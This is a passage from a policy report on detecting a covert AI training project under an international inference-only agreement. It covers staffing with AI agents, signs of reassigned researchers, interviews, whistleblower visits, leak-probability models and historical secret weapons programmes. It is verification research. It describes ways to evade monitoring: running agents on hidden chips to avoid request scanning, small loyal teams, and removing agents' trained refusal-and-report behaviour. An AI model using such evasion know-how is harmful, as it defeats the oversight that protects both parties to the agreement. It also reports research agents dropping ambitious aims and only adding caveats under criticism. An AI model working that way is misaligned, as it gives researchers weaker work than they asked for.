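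Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* comes closer to measuring the effect on staffing. Its author estimates, with low confidence, that AI makes Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast overall and about 1.75 times as fast at research engineering. If a whole team got the same speedup, 129 people could do the work of 200 at the lower rate, and 114 could at the higher one. At the fourfold rate in the title, which the author doesn't believe, 50 people would be enough. The estimate dates from the time of Claude Mythos, and the effect may have grown since.

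A large speed-up in one part of the work also makes the other parts bottlenecks. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because AI produces code so quickly. Even if agents did 80% of a 200-person team's work, the remaining 20% would still need 40 people. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more, but Anthropic hasn't measured anything close to that.

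OpenAI's evidence also suggests that AI is changing researchers' jobs faster than it is replacing researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

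When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, people stepped in at least once in more than half of them. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced, and OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities. But the agents have taken over some support work. Attendance has dropped at the sessions that several teams ran to help researchers with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. A hidden project could probably use agents in the same way and need fewer staff, mainly fewer engineers to maintain its software.

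The agents wouldn't cost much either. The median OpenAI researcher by usage was consuming more than $600 of inference a day, so 200 researchers at that rate would use about $120,000 a day. Where the agents run matters more. If they ran at a declared site, their requests would pass through the monitoring there, and Scher proposes software that would scan such requests for forbidden research. Running them on hidden chips would avoid that monitoring and take only a small part of the project's capacity, since inference needs relatively few chips.

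*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the best independent test of whether agents can replace research leads. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would grade a conference submission.

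The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas, much like those in the original papers, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats to their conclusions instead of redesigning the experiments. They finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

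Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who knew that an AI had written the work, may have favoured their own methods. Even so, the agents' main weakness was judging which results were worth pursuing, which is a research lead's job.

That weakness would matter less to a hidden project than to a company trying to invent something new. While an agreement halts frontier training, a state could get ahead by applying known methods on a larger scale, which takes more engineering than originality. The project would still need people to notice when a training run was going wrong and decide how to fix it, because a mistake could waste months of the hidden chips' time. Today's agents could therefore replace many engineers, but probably not the leads.

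A rival can't be sure that this will last. Users could find better ways to organise the approved models, and the hidden project might train a better research model for itself. Scher argues that once AI systems can do most of the research, a covert project will need only computing power. The people left would be mainly those who run and guard the buildings. Outsiders may not see this coming, because information about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*.

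### Three estimates

The table combines these figures into three cases. In the low case, the state leaves an existing data centre with 70,000 H100s undeclared, so it needs no builders. The site always has eight technicians and four guards on duty. The state starts from an existing frontier model and known methods, and AI makes its specialists four times as productive, so 50 of them can do the work of a team about the size of DeepSeek's.

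In the middle case, 200 specialists work with 500,000 H100s at 70 sites. AI agents save them time, but only enough to offset the difficulties of working in secret, such as not being able to hire openly or ask outsiders for help. The high case assumes a research team as large as the list of Gemini 1.5 contributors, little saving from AI, and 1.5 million H100s at 210 sites. The figures for site staff and builders in both cases use the assumptions given earlier. The number of managers and the division of specialists among roles are guesses.

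| Role | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research leads | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Training engineers | 30 | 130 | 700 |
| Data and evaluation staff | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Data-centre operators | 40 | 700 | 2,100 |
| Guards | 20 | 350 | 1,050 |
| Builders | 0 | 1,050 | 3,150 |
| Managers, buyers and security officers | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 120 | 2,350 | 7,700 |

Even the high total is far below the more than 100,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project. The totals depend much more on the number of sites than on how much AI raises the specialists' productivity. If AI made the specialists in the middle case four times as productive, the project would need about 6% (150) fewer people. If the state instead used seven existing data centres of 100 megawatts, each staffed like the one in the low case, it would need 420 operators and guards and no builders, and the total would fall to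 670.

AI has a much larger effect on the number of specialists. The 50 specialists in the low case equal 1% of the technical staff that Scher and colleagues counted at the top companies, the 200 in the middle case equal 4%, and the 1,200 in the high case equal 24%. The high case is also more than five times the number of authors on DeepSeek's papers. China would probably have to recruit from several companies at once for a team that large, while a team of 50 could come from a single laboratory.

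## What would reveal that researchers had been moved to a secret project?

A researcher who joins a secret project stops publishing, misses the conference she attends every year, and loses touch with former colleagues. Each of these changes has ordinary explanations, so a rival would learn little from one researcher's disappearance. It would learn much more if thirty researchers from the same few laboratories went quiet within months of each other.

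### The traces of a reassigned researcher

Analysts first need to know whom to watch, and they can find many of the people who have trained large models in the author lists of papers. Every few months, a government could repeat the kind of search that Zegart and Johnston made for DeepSeek and see who had dropped out of public view. The table lists the signs it might notice.

| Trace | What a rival can see openly | What needs spies or intercepts | Innocent explanation |
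|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and public code stop | Journals, conference papers, code sites | Internal reports and private code | Company secrecy, or promotion to management |
| Missed conferences | Programmes and speaker lists | Why the person stayed away | Visa trouble, cost or a new baby |
| New employer | Staff pages, career profiles, patents | Who really directs the person's work | Better pay, or redundancy |
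| Relocation | Addresses on papers, social media posts | Phone locations, travel bookings | Family, or a company's new campus |
| New travel limits | Published rules, press reports | The names on the list and the reasons | Fear of losing staff and technology |
| Broken contact with colleagues | Unanswered messages to friends abroad | Whom the person talks to now | A legitimate employer's security rules |

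Missing papers are a weaker sign of secret work than they used to be. Physicists had published freely on nuclear fission, so a Soviet physicist in the 1940s could notice that American papers on it had stopped. AI companies already keep many of their training methods secret. If a rule also restricted research, as the MIRI draft does, most of the remaining publication would end lawfully, and the suspicious sign would then be a new method rather than missing papers. Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method in a permitted medium-sized training run as evidence of forbidden research.

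Changes of employer and address are most useful together. If twenty engineers who train AI models left three companies for the same obscure institute, and the institute's town had just acquired a large substation, analysts would know where to look with satellites. Career profiles might show the moves, but people often leave them out of date. If the engineers hadn't updated theirs, only phone records, travel bookings or an informant would show where they went each morning.

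Some missing researchers will have gone to secret work that the rule allows. Armed forces could still run approved models, and a specialist who joined a military laboratory to help with that work would disappear from public view in much the same way as one who joined a hidden training project.

### Why the first months would be the noisiest

A training ban would itself put many specialists out of work. Some would move to companies that run existing models, others would go abroad or leave the field, and nearly all would stop doing the work that had made them visible.

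Suppose a rival watches 300 specialists in one country, and in a normal year 10% of them, or 30, go quiet for innocent reasons. If a secret project took ten of the 300, the expected total would rise only to about 39, because some of the ten would have gone quiet anyway. Chance alone would produce a total at least that high in roughly one year in twenty. Now suppose that 40% go quiet for innocent reasons in the first year of a ban. The same project would raise the expected total from 120 to 126, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in four. The rival also wouldn't know that 40% was normal, because there would be no earlier ban to compare with.

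So a hidden project would probably recruit in the months when recruitment was hardest to see. Each side could reduce the problem by recording where the other's specialists worked before the ban took effect, and by helping them find visible jobs afterwards. The International Science and Technology Center began in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work and in touch with foreign scientists. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for tracking specialists and for offering incentives as well as penalties. A similar fund for AI researchers would leave fewer of them with a reason to accept secret work and make those who did easier to spot.

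### China's travel limits as an ambiguous sign

China already restricts travel by some AI specialists, although it has signed no agreement that would give it a reason to hide them. In March 2025 Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, citing data leaks, technology theft and poaching (The Decoder, *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*). By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that officials choose people based on their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer.

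Tighter rules followed in September. A regulation that took effect on the 15th restricts travel out of China by people the authorities suspect of threatening industrial or technological security, according to The Standard's *China expands overseas travel curbs for top AI talent*. Later that month, Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need approval, even for short trips abroad. Except for the published regulation, these accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the Chinese ministry Bloomberg contacted did not comment.

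The more obvious motive for China's travel limits on AI experts is to keep talent and technology from leaving. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, in *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, that it was hardly surprising China wanted to keep its talent when American companies were offering the salaries of sports stars. Chinese officials had also grown more worried about losing technology when Meta paid $2 billion for Manus, an AI company that had started in China and moved to Singapore. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the purchase. An American analyst could still read the limits as preparation for a secret programme, because they fall on people whom such a programme would want and Beijing has long applied similar ones to nuclear scientists.

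If a secret project and a fear of losing staff would lead to much the same limits, the limits should barely change a rival's mind. Suppose China would impose them in 90% of cases if it had a secret project, and in 60% of cases if it only feared losing staff. A rival that had put the chance of a secret project at 10% should raise it to about 14%.

The travel limits also make other signs harder to interpret. When researchers need permission to travel, their absence from a conference in Vienna is very weak evidence that they have joined a secret project. A sudden change would be stronger evidence, for example if China signed an inference-only agreement and a month later extended the limits to hundreds of junior training engineers.

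### Staff lists, interviews and resident auditors

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published in July 2025, describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors for quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. According to the paper, these last three are the quickest to set up because they need no new technology, but their effectiveness is unclear.

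Interviews and employment tracking both depend on a staff declaration, which lists the relevant specialists and where each one works. The state must be able to produce any researcher it has declared when asked, or explain why it can't. It might leave people off the list or send impostors. To detect this, the verifier could compare the list with publications and social media, check whether its length is normal for the work described, and test whether people know what their supposed jobs require. Each impostor would also be another person who could report the deception.

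Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would interview researchers who used to do the work that the agreement restricts, or who now work in neighbouring fields, and would track where they are employed. The two countries would also place their own auditors in selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories. An international research-control office would coordinate the interviews and compile the findings for the coalition's governing council, keeping as much of the detail confidential as possible.

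Each country would also have a domestic agency that stayed in touch with the relevant researchers, told them what was forbidden and penalised violations. A government would need such an agency to enforce the ban, but a dishonest one could use the agency's contacts to choose recruits for a secret project.

Resident auditors have a precedent in the United States, where nuclear regulators permanently station two inspectors at every commercial power plant. An auditor who came in every day would notice empty desks and unexplained secondments sooner than an interviewer who came once a year. But an auditor at one laboratory could see only what happened there, and the host government would suspect him of spying on everything else in the building.

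Interviews reach more people, but they only help if somebody gives something away. Suppose that 50 of a country's 1,000 declared specialists work on a secret project. If the verifier interviews 60 specialists at random, it has about a 95% chance of meeting at least one of the 50. But if each of the 50 has only a 5% chance of giving something away in an interview, the verifier's chance of learning anything about the project falls to about 14%.

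Better lie detection could raise that figure, and one recent system reportedly told liars from truthful people with 98% accuracy. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, notes that this was in a laboratory and expects worse results in the field. Even at 98%, testing all 1,000 specialists would flag about 49 of the 50 liars, along with 19 honest people. If there were only five liars, it would still flag about 20 honest people, so most of the accusations would be false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* declines to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

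One weakness of the MIRI draft is that the researcher's own government may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Its authors accept this to protect interviewees. Oversight would discourage a foreign interviewer from bullying a researcher or probing for trade secrets, but it would also let an official of the state under suspicion hear any confession.

### Protecting whistleblowers from their own state

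An employee who wanted to report a hidden project would have to get a message past the government running it. Encrypted web connections and anonymity software such as Tor protect messages in transit, but they are little help if a camera records her screen or the state has tampered with her computer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes that whistleblowers talk to the verifier in person, in a building near their workplace that the verifier physically secures.

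A whistleblower who went alone to report would give herself away, so the agreement would require the state to send many of its relevant employees on brief, routine visits to the place where reports are taken. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, whether or not they had something to report, so that officials watching the door could not tell who had talked.

Employees might also hold useful evidence without knowing it. An engineer might believe that her work was legal and be unaware that her employer had described it falsely to inspectors. During a visit she could read the parts of the employer's declaration that concerned her and say whether they were accurate. The paper suggests a simple arrangement for this, using an ordinary computer onto which the employer has loaded its declaration:

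1. Representatives of the state and the verifier both supervise the room, but neither can see the screen or keyboard.
2. The employee reads the relevant claims.
3. The verifier takes away a fingerprint of the files, which it can use to confirm that the employer has made the same claims elsewhere.

Her government thus cannot watch the employee while she reads, and the verifier cannot read the company's secrets. The two governments would also agree beforehand on what an employee may disclose. She could describe a suspected violation and say where to look, but could not hand over a model, its data or its code. Her government could ask employees afterwards whether the verifier had pressed them for more.

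The paper also suggests encouraging whistleblowers through measures including training, changes in workplace culture, money and asylum. Financial rewards can be large. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers, who receive 10 to 30% of the fines their information helps to bring about. A treaty would probably generate no such fines, so the rival government would have to fund the rewards. Rewards also attract false accusations, and the paper proposes limiting these by paying only when independent evidence confirms a tip.

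Asylum is harder to deliver because whistleblowers may have families. A Chinese executive whose spouse and children need permission to travel could not count on bringing them. The verifier could instead offer to protect the source's identity. Equal visits would help, but if the verifier acted on a fact known to just three people, the state would have only three suspects. The verifier might need to use the tip quietly, perhaps to choose a site for closer satellite surveillance, and challenge the state only after it had other evidence to cite.

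The scheme would also be hard to apply to the whole supply chain. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud division each have about 100,000 employees, so the paper proposes sending mainly the most relevant ones. The scheme would fail if everyone who knew enough to report the project stayed loyal.

### How likely is a leak?

The chance of a leak depends on how many people know the secret and for how long. Let N be the number of people who know about the project, t the number of years it lasts, and p the chance that any one of them leaks it in a given year. If leaks are rare and independent, the expected number is pNt, and the chance of at least one is

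1 − exp(−pNt)

For illustration, suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the secret in any given year. Over three years, a project with 2,000 people would have a 45% chance of at least one leak, and a project with 200 people would have a 6% chance.

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate p from three American scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. He wanted to test whether claims such as a faked moon landing could be true, given how many people would have had to keep quiet.

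| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass internet surveillance by the National Security Agency | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The highest estimate is about sixty times the lowest. The next table applies the simpler formula above to both estimates and to the illustrative rate between them. Its first and last rows use the low and high headcounts for a hidden project, assuming everyone involved knows its purpose.

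| People who know | Chance of a leak in three years, lowest rate | 1 in 10,000 | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.1% | 4% | 8% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 6% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 45% | 77% |
| 7,700 | 9% | 90% | Over 99% |

For a project known to 2,000 people, the formula can give anything from "almost certainly no leak" to "probably a leak". It is useful for estimating how much difference a smaller team makes, but not for predicting how long a particular secret will last.

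Grimes acknowledges that he could use only exposed conspiracies, so his rates are too high if many others have stayed secret. He thinks that his generous headcounts, which lower the rates, more than make up for this. The 30,000 people in the surveillance case, for example, were the agency's entire staff, and most of them probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 1,000 knew, the estimated rate would be thirty times higher. He also warns that p probably varies considerably between conspiracies, depending on how committed the participants are.

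Grimes also made a mathematical error, treating the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a year as the yearly rate of leaks, which should be pN. This makes little difference for small groups (it would lower the 45% above to 42%), but it means the rate can never exceed one leak a year, however many people are involved. He estimated that a moon-landing hoax by 411,000 people would last 3.7 years. Without this ceiling, the same value of p would give 1.8 years.

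In another version of his model, the conspirators gradually die and the calculated chance that the secret has already come out falls over time. That is impossible, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which restates the model, corrects this by adding up the risk over time.

### Why leaks are not independent

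The formula treats each participant's chance of talking as independent of everyone else's. In a real project, one security service vets everybody, the same rules determine who knows what, and the same events affect everyone's morale. An accident, an alarming test result or the arrest of a popular colleague might make many people willing to talk at once, while a well-run project might keep all of them quiet for years.

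If the staff are all similarly likely to leak, but the rival doesn't know how likely, the chance of a leak is usually lower than the average rate suggests. Suppose the rival thinks the staff are equally likely to be disciplined, with each person having a 0.2 in 10,000 chance of leaking per year, or resentful, with a 1.8 in 10,000 chance. The average is 1 in 10,000, which would give 2,000 people a 45% chance of at least one leak over three years. But the chance is 11% if they are disciplined and 66% if they are resentful, or 39% overall. Even if nothing leaks for years, there might still be a secret project with disciplined staff.

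The formula also assumes that a project in its fifth year is as likely to leak in the next month as a new one. People who had spent five years on illegal work might have grown angrier about it, or they might have too much to lose by exposing it.

A leak must also come early enough to be useful. In the earlier example of a twelve-month project, the staff would have seven months to expose it. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, even 2,000 people would have only an 11% chance of doing so. Deterrence required an 80% chance in that example, so a rival can't rely on spontaneous leaks to detect the project.

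### A public exposé and a recruited source

Grimes's cases ended in public scandals, but a rival government needs only one person to tell it privately, which could happen much earlier. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI laboratory, spent about five years writing hundreds of letters to his superiors, who ignored them. A foreign intelligence service looking for a dissatisfied employee would have had plenty of time to find him.

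A spy could also get useful information from more people than a journalist could. A builder who doesn't know what a hall is for can't expose a secret training project, but he can tell an intelligence officer where the hall is and how much cooling it has. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists suppliers, maintenance workers, and finance, procurement and legal staff among those who might know of an undeclared data centre. Trying to hide a data centre from satellites can also create witnesses. A state that built one underwater, for instance, might have to hire one of the few companies that know how.

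A public exposé gives other governments something they can check, and the exposed state would find it hard to carry on as if nothing had happened. A secret source can keep reporting on a project's progress, but the rival may be unable to show anyone else the evidence without endangering the source. The rival could still resume its own training, but to persuade other countries to impose sanctions, it would probably need evidence it could share. International inspectors still often depend on secret intelligence, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies instead of discovering them itself.

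Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at the research organisation RAND, thinks AI specialists may be unusual sources. Money, ideology, coercion and ego still motivate people to spy, but many AI specialists also have mixed feelings about their work. Some would be drawn to helping America win a race against China. Others would consider that trivial compared with the risk of human extinction, and would want to hear that only the United States could ensure that AI developed safely. An inference-only rule might make concern about extinction a stronger motive, since a researcher who feared AI could see telling the rival about a secret project as a way to save the agreement.

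The officers who meet these people may not recognise the significance of what they hear. Mulligan writes that the CIA's system for telling officers what to look for is too slow for AI, and that all officers need to learn the basics of the subject. An offhand remark about a cluster that keeps losing chips might reveal more about a hidden training project than a stolen strategy paper would, but only to someone who understood what it implied.

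AI also makes spying harder. Cameras and pattern-recognition software can track a suspected intelligence officer through a city, identify a stranger who brushes past him, and search old recordings for earlier meetings. Mulligan still expects human sources to become more important, partly because AI will fill other channels with disinformation, but would-be sources will also produce some of that disinformation. A ministry employee with a plausible title who needed money could use a language model to invent a secret project, sell the story to the officer, and supply new details whenever he asked. The rival might then abandon a sound agreement because of false evidence.

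A spy inside a laboratory who could confirm that nobody was training a forbidden model could also steal the weights of an approved one. The inspected state couldn't tell which the rival wanted, so it would have reason to hunt for every source, including those who were helping to sustain the agreement. An agreement could reduce that problem by providing legal channels such as the whistleblower visits.

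### Do open and closed societies leak differently?

The three scandals Grimes studied all took place in the United States, so they are weak evidence of how often secrets leak in China. People who want to expose the government there have no independent press or courts to turn to, and they face closer surveillance. In the United States, an unhappy engineer can go to a newspaper, a member of Congress or a lawyer. American researchers also change jobs freely, and anyone in Beijing can read American company filings, records of planning disputes and career profiles.

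If Americans are more likely to leak, an absence of leaks from the United States is more reassuring than one from China. Suppose each country begins with a 10% suspicion that the other has a secret project known to 2,000 people. Suppose also that each person's chance of leaking in a given year is 1 in 10,000 in the United States and a fifth of that in China, as a guess. After three years without a leak, China's suspicion of the United States should fall to 5.7%, while American suspicion of China should fall only to 9%.

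On this evidence, the rule would be somewhat more believable from the United States, but the difference is easy to exaggerate, since the Tuskegee study withheld treatment for 25 years and the surveillance programme ran for about six. An American project with vetted staff and criminal penalties for disclosure might leak no more often than a Chinese one. China's secrecy also hurts China, because it gives honest Chinese researchers fewer ways to show a rival that they have nothing to hide.

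The imbalance is reversed for chips, where China has more reason to worry about hidden American hardware than the United States has about hidden Chinese hardware. Negotiators might propose a trade in which China allows more interviews and staff visits and the United States opens its chip records. China would probably resist, because its travel limits suggest that it sees contact between its leading researchers and foreigners as dangerous.

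### Could a small team stay hidden?

The argument that personnel moves are hard to hide is strongest for large projects. If a state suddenly needed 1,200 specialists, many of them would be on foreign watch lists, and their absence would be hard to explain even in the confusion after a ban. With thousands of builders and technicians as well, the project would probably produce some evidence within a few years. The leak formula supports this except at Grimes's lowest rate, and it doesn't count what a rival's spies and analysts might find for themselves.

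A team of fifty could avoid leaving most of these traces. Its members might keep their homes, and their jobs and titles at a single laboratory, since the laboratory would still have plenty of permitted work under an inference-only rule. They could use hidden chips remotely over a private network. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* names a small, carefully vetted and closely watched group as the main threat to personnel monitoring. Grimes thinks secrets last mainly because few people know them, not because those people are unusually discreet. If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking per year, a team of fifty would have a 1.5% chance of a leak in three years. Even at Grimes's highest rate, the chance would be less than 4%.

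More capable AI agents would let a secret project run with an even smaller team, leaving fewer people who might inform on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that developers could train such agents to refuse forbidden work and report it. Someone could remove that behaviour, but that person would be another potential witness.

The absence of leaks and missing researchers should do little to reassure a rival that there is no small secret project. The rival should focus on the few hundred people who have directed very large training runs, because a hidden team would probably still need some of them. A few inspectors could interview 300 people privately twice a year, at almost no cost compared with monitoring the chips. The interviews would reveal a project only if someone chose to talk or lied badly. If the state had picked ten loyal leads and kept them in their old offices,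 the rival would probably have to find the project through its chips, its power supply or a well-placed spy.

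## How long did earlier secret weapons programmes stay hidden?

Rivals learned of some earlier secret weapons programmes within months and missed others for more than a decade. The size of the workforce didn't reliably predict how long a programme stayed hidden, although the biggest, the Manhattan Project, was the one a rival noticed soonest. Usually somebody with inside knowledge talked, and satellites or inspectors helped confirm the report. But in Iraq in 2002, informants, purchasing records and satellite images all seemed to point to weapons programmes that didn't exist.

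### The Manhattan Project

The Soviet Union, a wartime ally and future rival of the United States, heard about the American effort to build an atomic bomb before the US Army took charge of it in 1942. Soviet intelligence reported large British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. The American project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*

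Soviet physicists had already learned from published research that a bomb might be possible. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, based his case for military work on recent papers, most of them from abroad. In 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from new foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. The Nuclear Museum records that he had co-discovered the spontaneous fission of uranium two years earlier, so he was well placed to notice the gap.

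Flyorov could infer that a programme existed, but not how large it was or how the bomb would work. Spies supplied much of this information. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says they passed on the design of the plutonium bomb and information about enriching uranium. Most of them acted out of political conviction. Several agencies divided the work of catching spies, and the Manhattan Project's wartime security officers couldn't be choosy about whom the project hired. A hidden AI project would have a similar hiring problem if it needed some of the few hundred people who have directed very large training runs.

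The American government also investigated more than 1,500 leaks of secret information about the project, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Even if all 129,000 people had worked on it for three years, that would be about 39 investigations a year for every 10,000 people, roughly forty times the illustrative leak rate of 1 in 10,000. But most careless remarks never reach a rival. Germany apparently never found out how far the Americans had got, and its captured physicists at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. Germany had no equivalent of the Soviet Union's sympathisers inside the project.

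The Soviet Union learned of the American programme early but responded slowly. Stalin started only a small project in late 1942 or early 1943, in response to intelligence reports and pressure from his scientists, according to the Wilson Center's *Pervukhin, Mikhail*. In September 1944 the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, was still asking the head of the secret police for proper support, and called the situation "completely unsatisfactory" in *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about eight years after the first reports and four years after the Americans, so its early discovery did not prevent an American monopoly. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying probably saved the Soviet Union some time, but that the country could have built a bomb within a few years without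 it.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned an entire class of weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own programme, largely through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that presented itself as a civilian drugs and vaccines organisation. Estimates of the programme's workforce in the late 1980s go as high as about 60,000 people.

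The first strong sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax spores accidentally escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The following year, the United States accused Moscow of a possible violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that plausible. Outsiders could not settle the dispute because they had no access to the city.

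Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, resolved most of the uncertainty about the Soviet programme. He defected to Britain during a trip to France in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the treaty took effect, and described work on plague that would resist antibiotics. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private and obtained visits to several sites in 1991. Their experts saw suspicious equipment, but Soviet officials denied any weapons work. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a much fuller account of the programme's organisation and output. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year.

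A rival would need to discover a violation of an inference-only rule much sooner than this. The Soviet Union had more than a decade to develop the weapons, and the West escaped harm because Moscow never used them in a war. Russia has never opened its military biological laboratories to Western inspectors, so even the defectors' accounts left some doubt.

Pasechnik could defect because his superiors let him travel. China's rules on foreign trips by AI specialists would make such defections harder, whatever Beijing's reason for them. The case also shows how badly detection can fail when a banned programme looks like a permitted industry. Biopreparat made real medical products, just as a laboratory with a hidden training team could keep running approved models.

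### Iraq's uranium enrichment before 1991

Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Iraq then began enriching uranium in secret, with a staff that grew to several thousand. It relied mainly on huge electromagnets, as the Manhattan Project had. Other countries had long since dropped this method as inefficient, and few Western analysts were looking for it.

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its declared nuclear sites and checked the material there. They found nothing wrong. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that parts of Iraq's secret programme operated in buildings next to the ones the inspectors were checking.

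The secret lasted about nine years, and ended only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. Intelligence agencies and routine inspections had not uncovered the programme, but the ceasefire gave inspectors much wider powers. In June 1991, after a defector had described the equipment, they photographed the magnets on lorries as Iraqi guards fired into the air. Baker thinks Iraq had nearly succeeded in building a bomb.

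Iraq was the worst failure of the older inspection system but not the only one. According to Baker, Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret nuclear facilities under the same kind of agreement, and inspectors missed them all. But no state has tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a site under those inspections. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material. Its success at declared sites seems to have pushed cheats to undeclared ones, as perfect monitoring of declared data centres would.

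### Iran's sites at Natanz and Fordow

In the mid-1980s, Iran began secret work on centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Around 2000 it started building a large plant near Natanz, with underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges. An exiled opposition group publicly named the site in August 2002, though some Western agencies had probably spotted it already. Commercial satellite images showed the construction within months, and IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003.

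Iran kept its centrifuge programme secret for about seventeen years, but it kept the Natanz plant secret for only about two. Natanz did not begin enriching uranium until 2006, so other governments had more than three years to respond. They negotiated, secured a temporary suspension, and later imposed sanctions.

Fordow was smaller and better protected. Iran built it inside a mountain near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. In September 2009 Iran wrote to the IAEA about a new plant, apparently because it knew that the site had been discovered. A few days later the American, French and British leaders announced that they had found it. Their intelligence agencies had been following the site for some time. Fordow began enriching uranium only at the end of 2011.

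Rivals detected the Fordow plant before Iran finished it, but their response did not stop Iran from completing it. The 2015 nuclear agreement later restricted the plant, and the United States bombed both sites in June 2025.

### The Iraqi programmes that did not exist

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. All the usual kinds of evidence seemed to support this. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, which some analysts thought were for centrifuges. An Iraqi defector in Germany described mobile laboratories for making germs. Satellites photographed lorries at suspected chemical depots. Iraq also could not account for weapons and materials it had once owned.

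The tubes were for artillery rockets, the defector had lied, and the lorries had innocent uses. Inspectors had returned in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

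The inspectors came closest to the truth, but too few people in Washington were willing to accept a search that found nothing as evidence. Many analysts remembered how badly they had underestimated Iraq before 1991. As the false-alarm calculation implies, a verifier that starts out very suspicious won't be much reassured when inspectors find nothing.

Accounting for Iraq's weapons is the closest parallel to counting AI chips. Iraq secretly destroyed much of its stock in 1991 and kept poor records, so it could never show what had happened to all of it, and other governments took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons. If smuggled or scrapped chips could not be traced, a rival might likewise suspect a hidden project when there was none.

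### Knowing that a programme exists and knowing its scale

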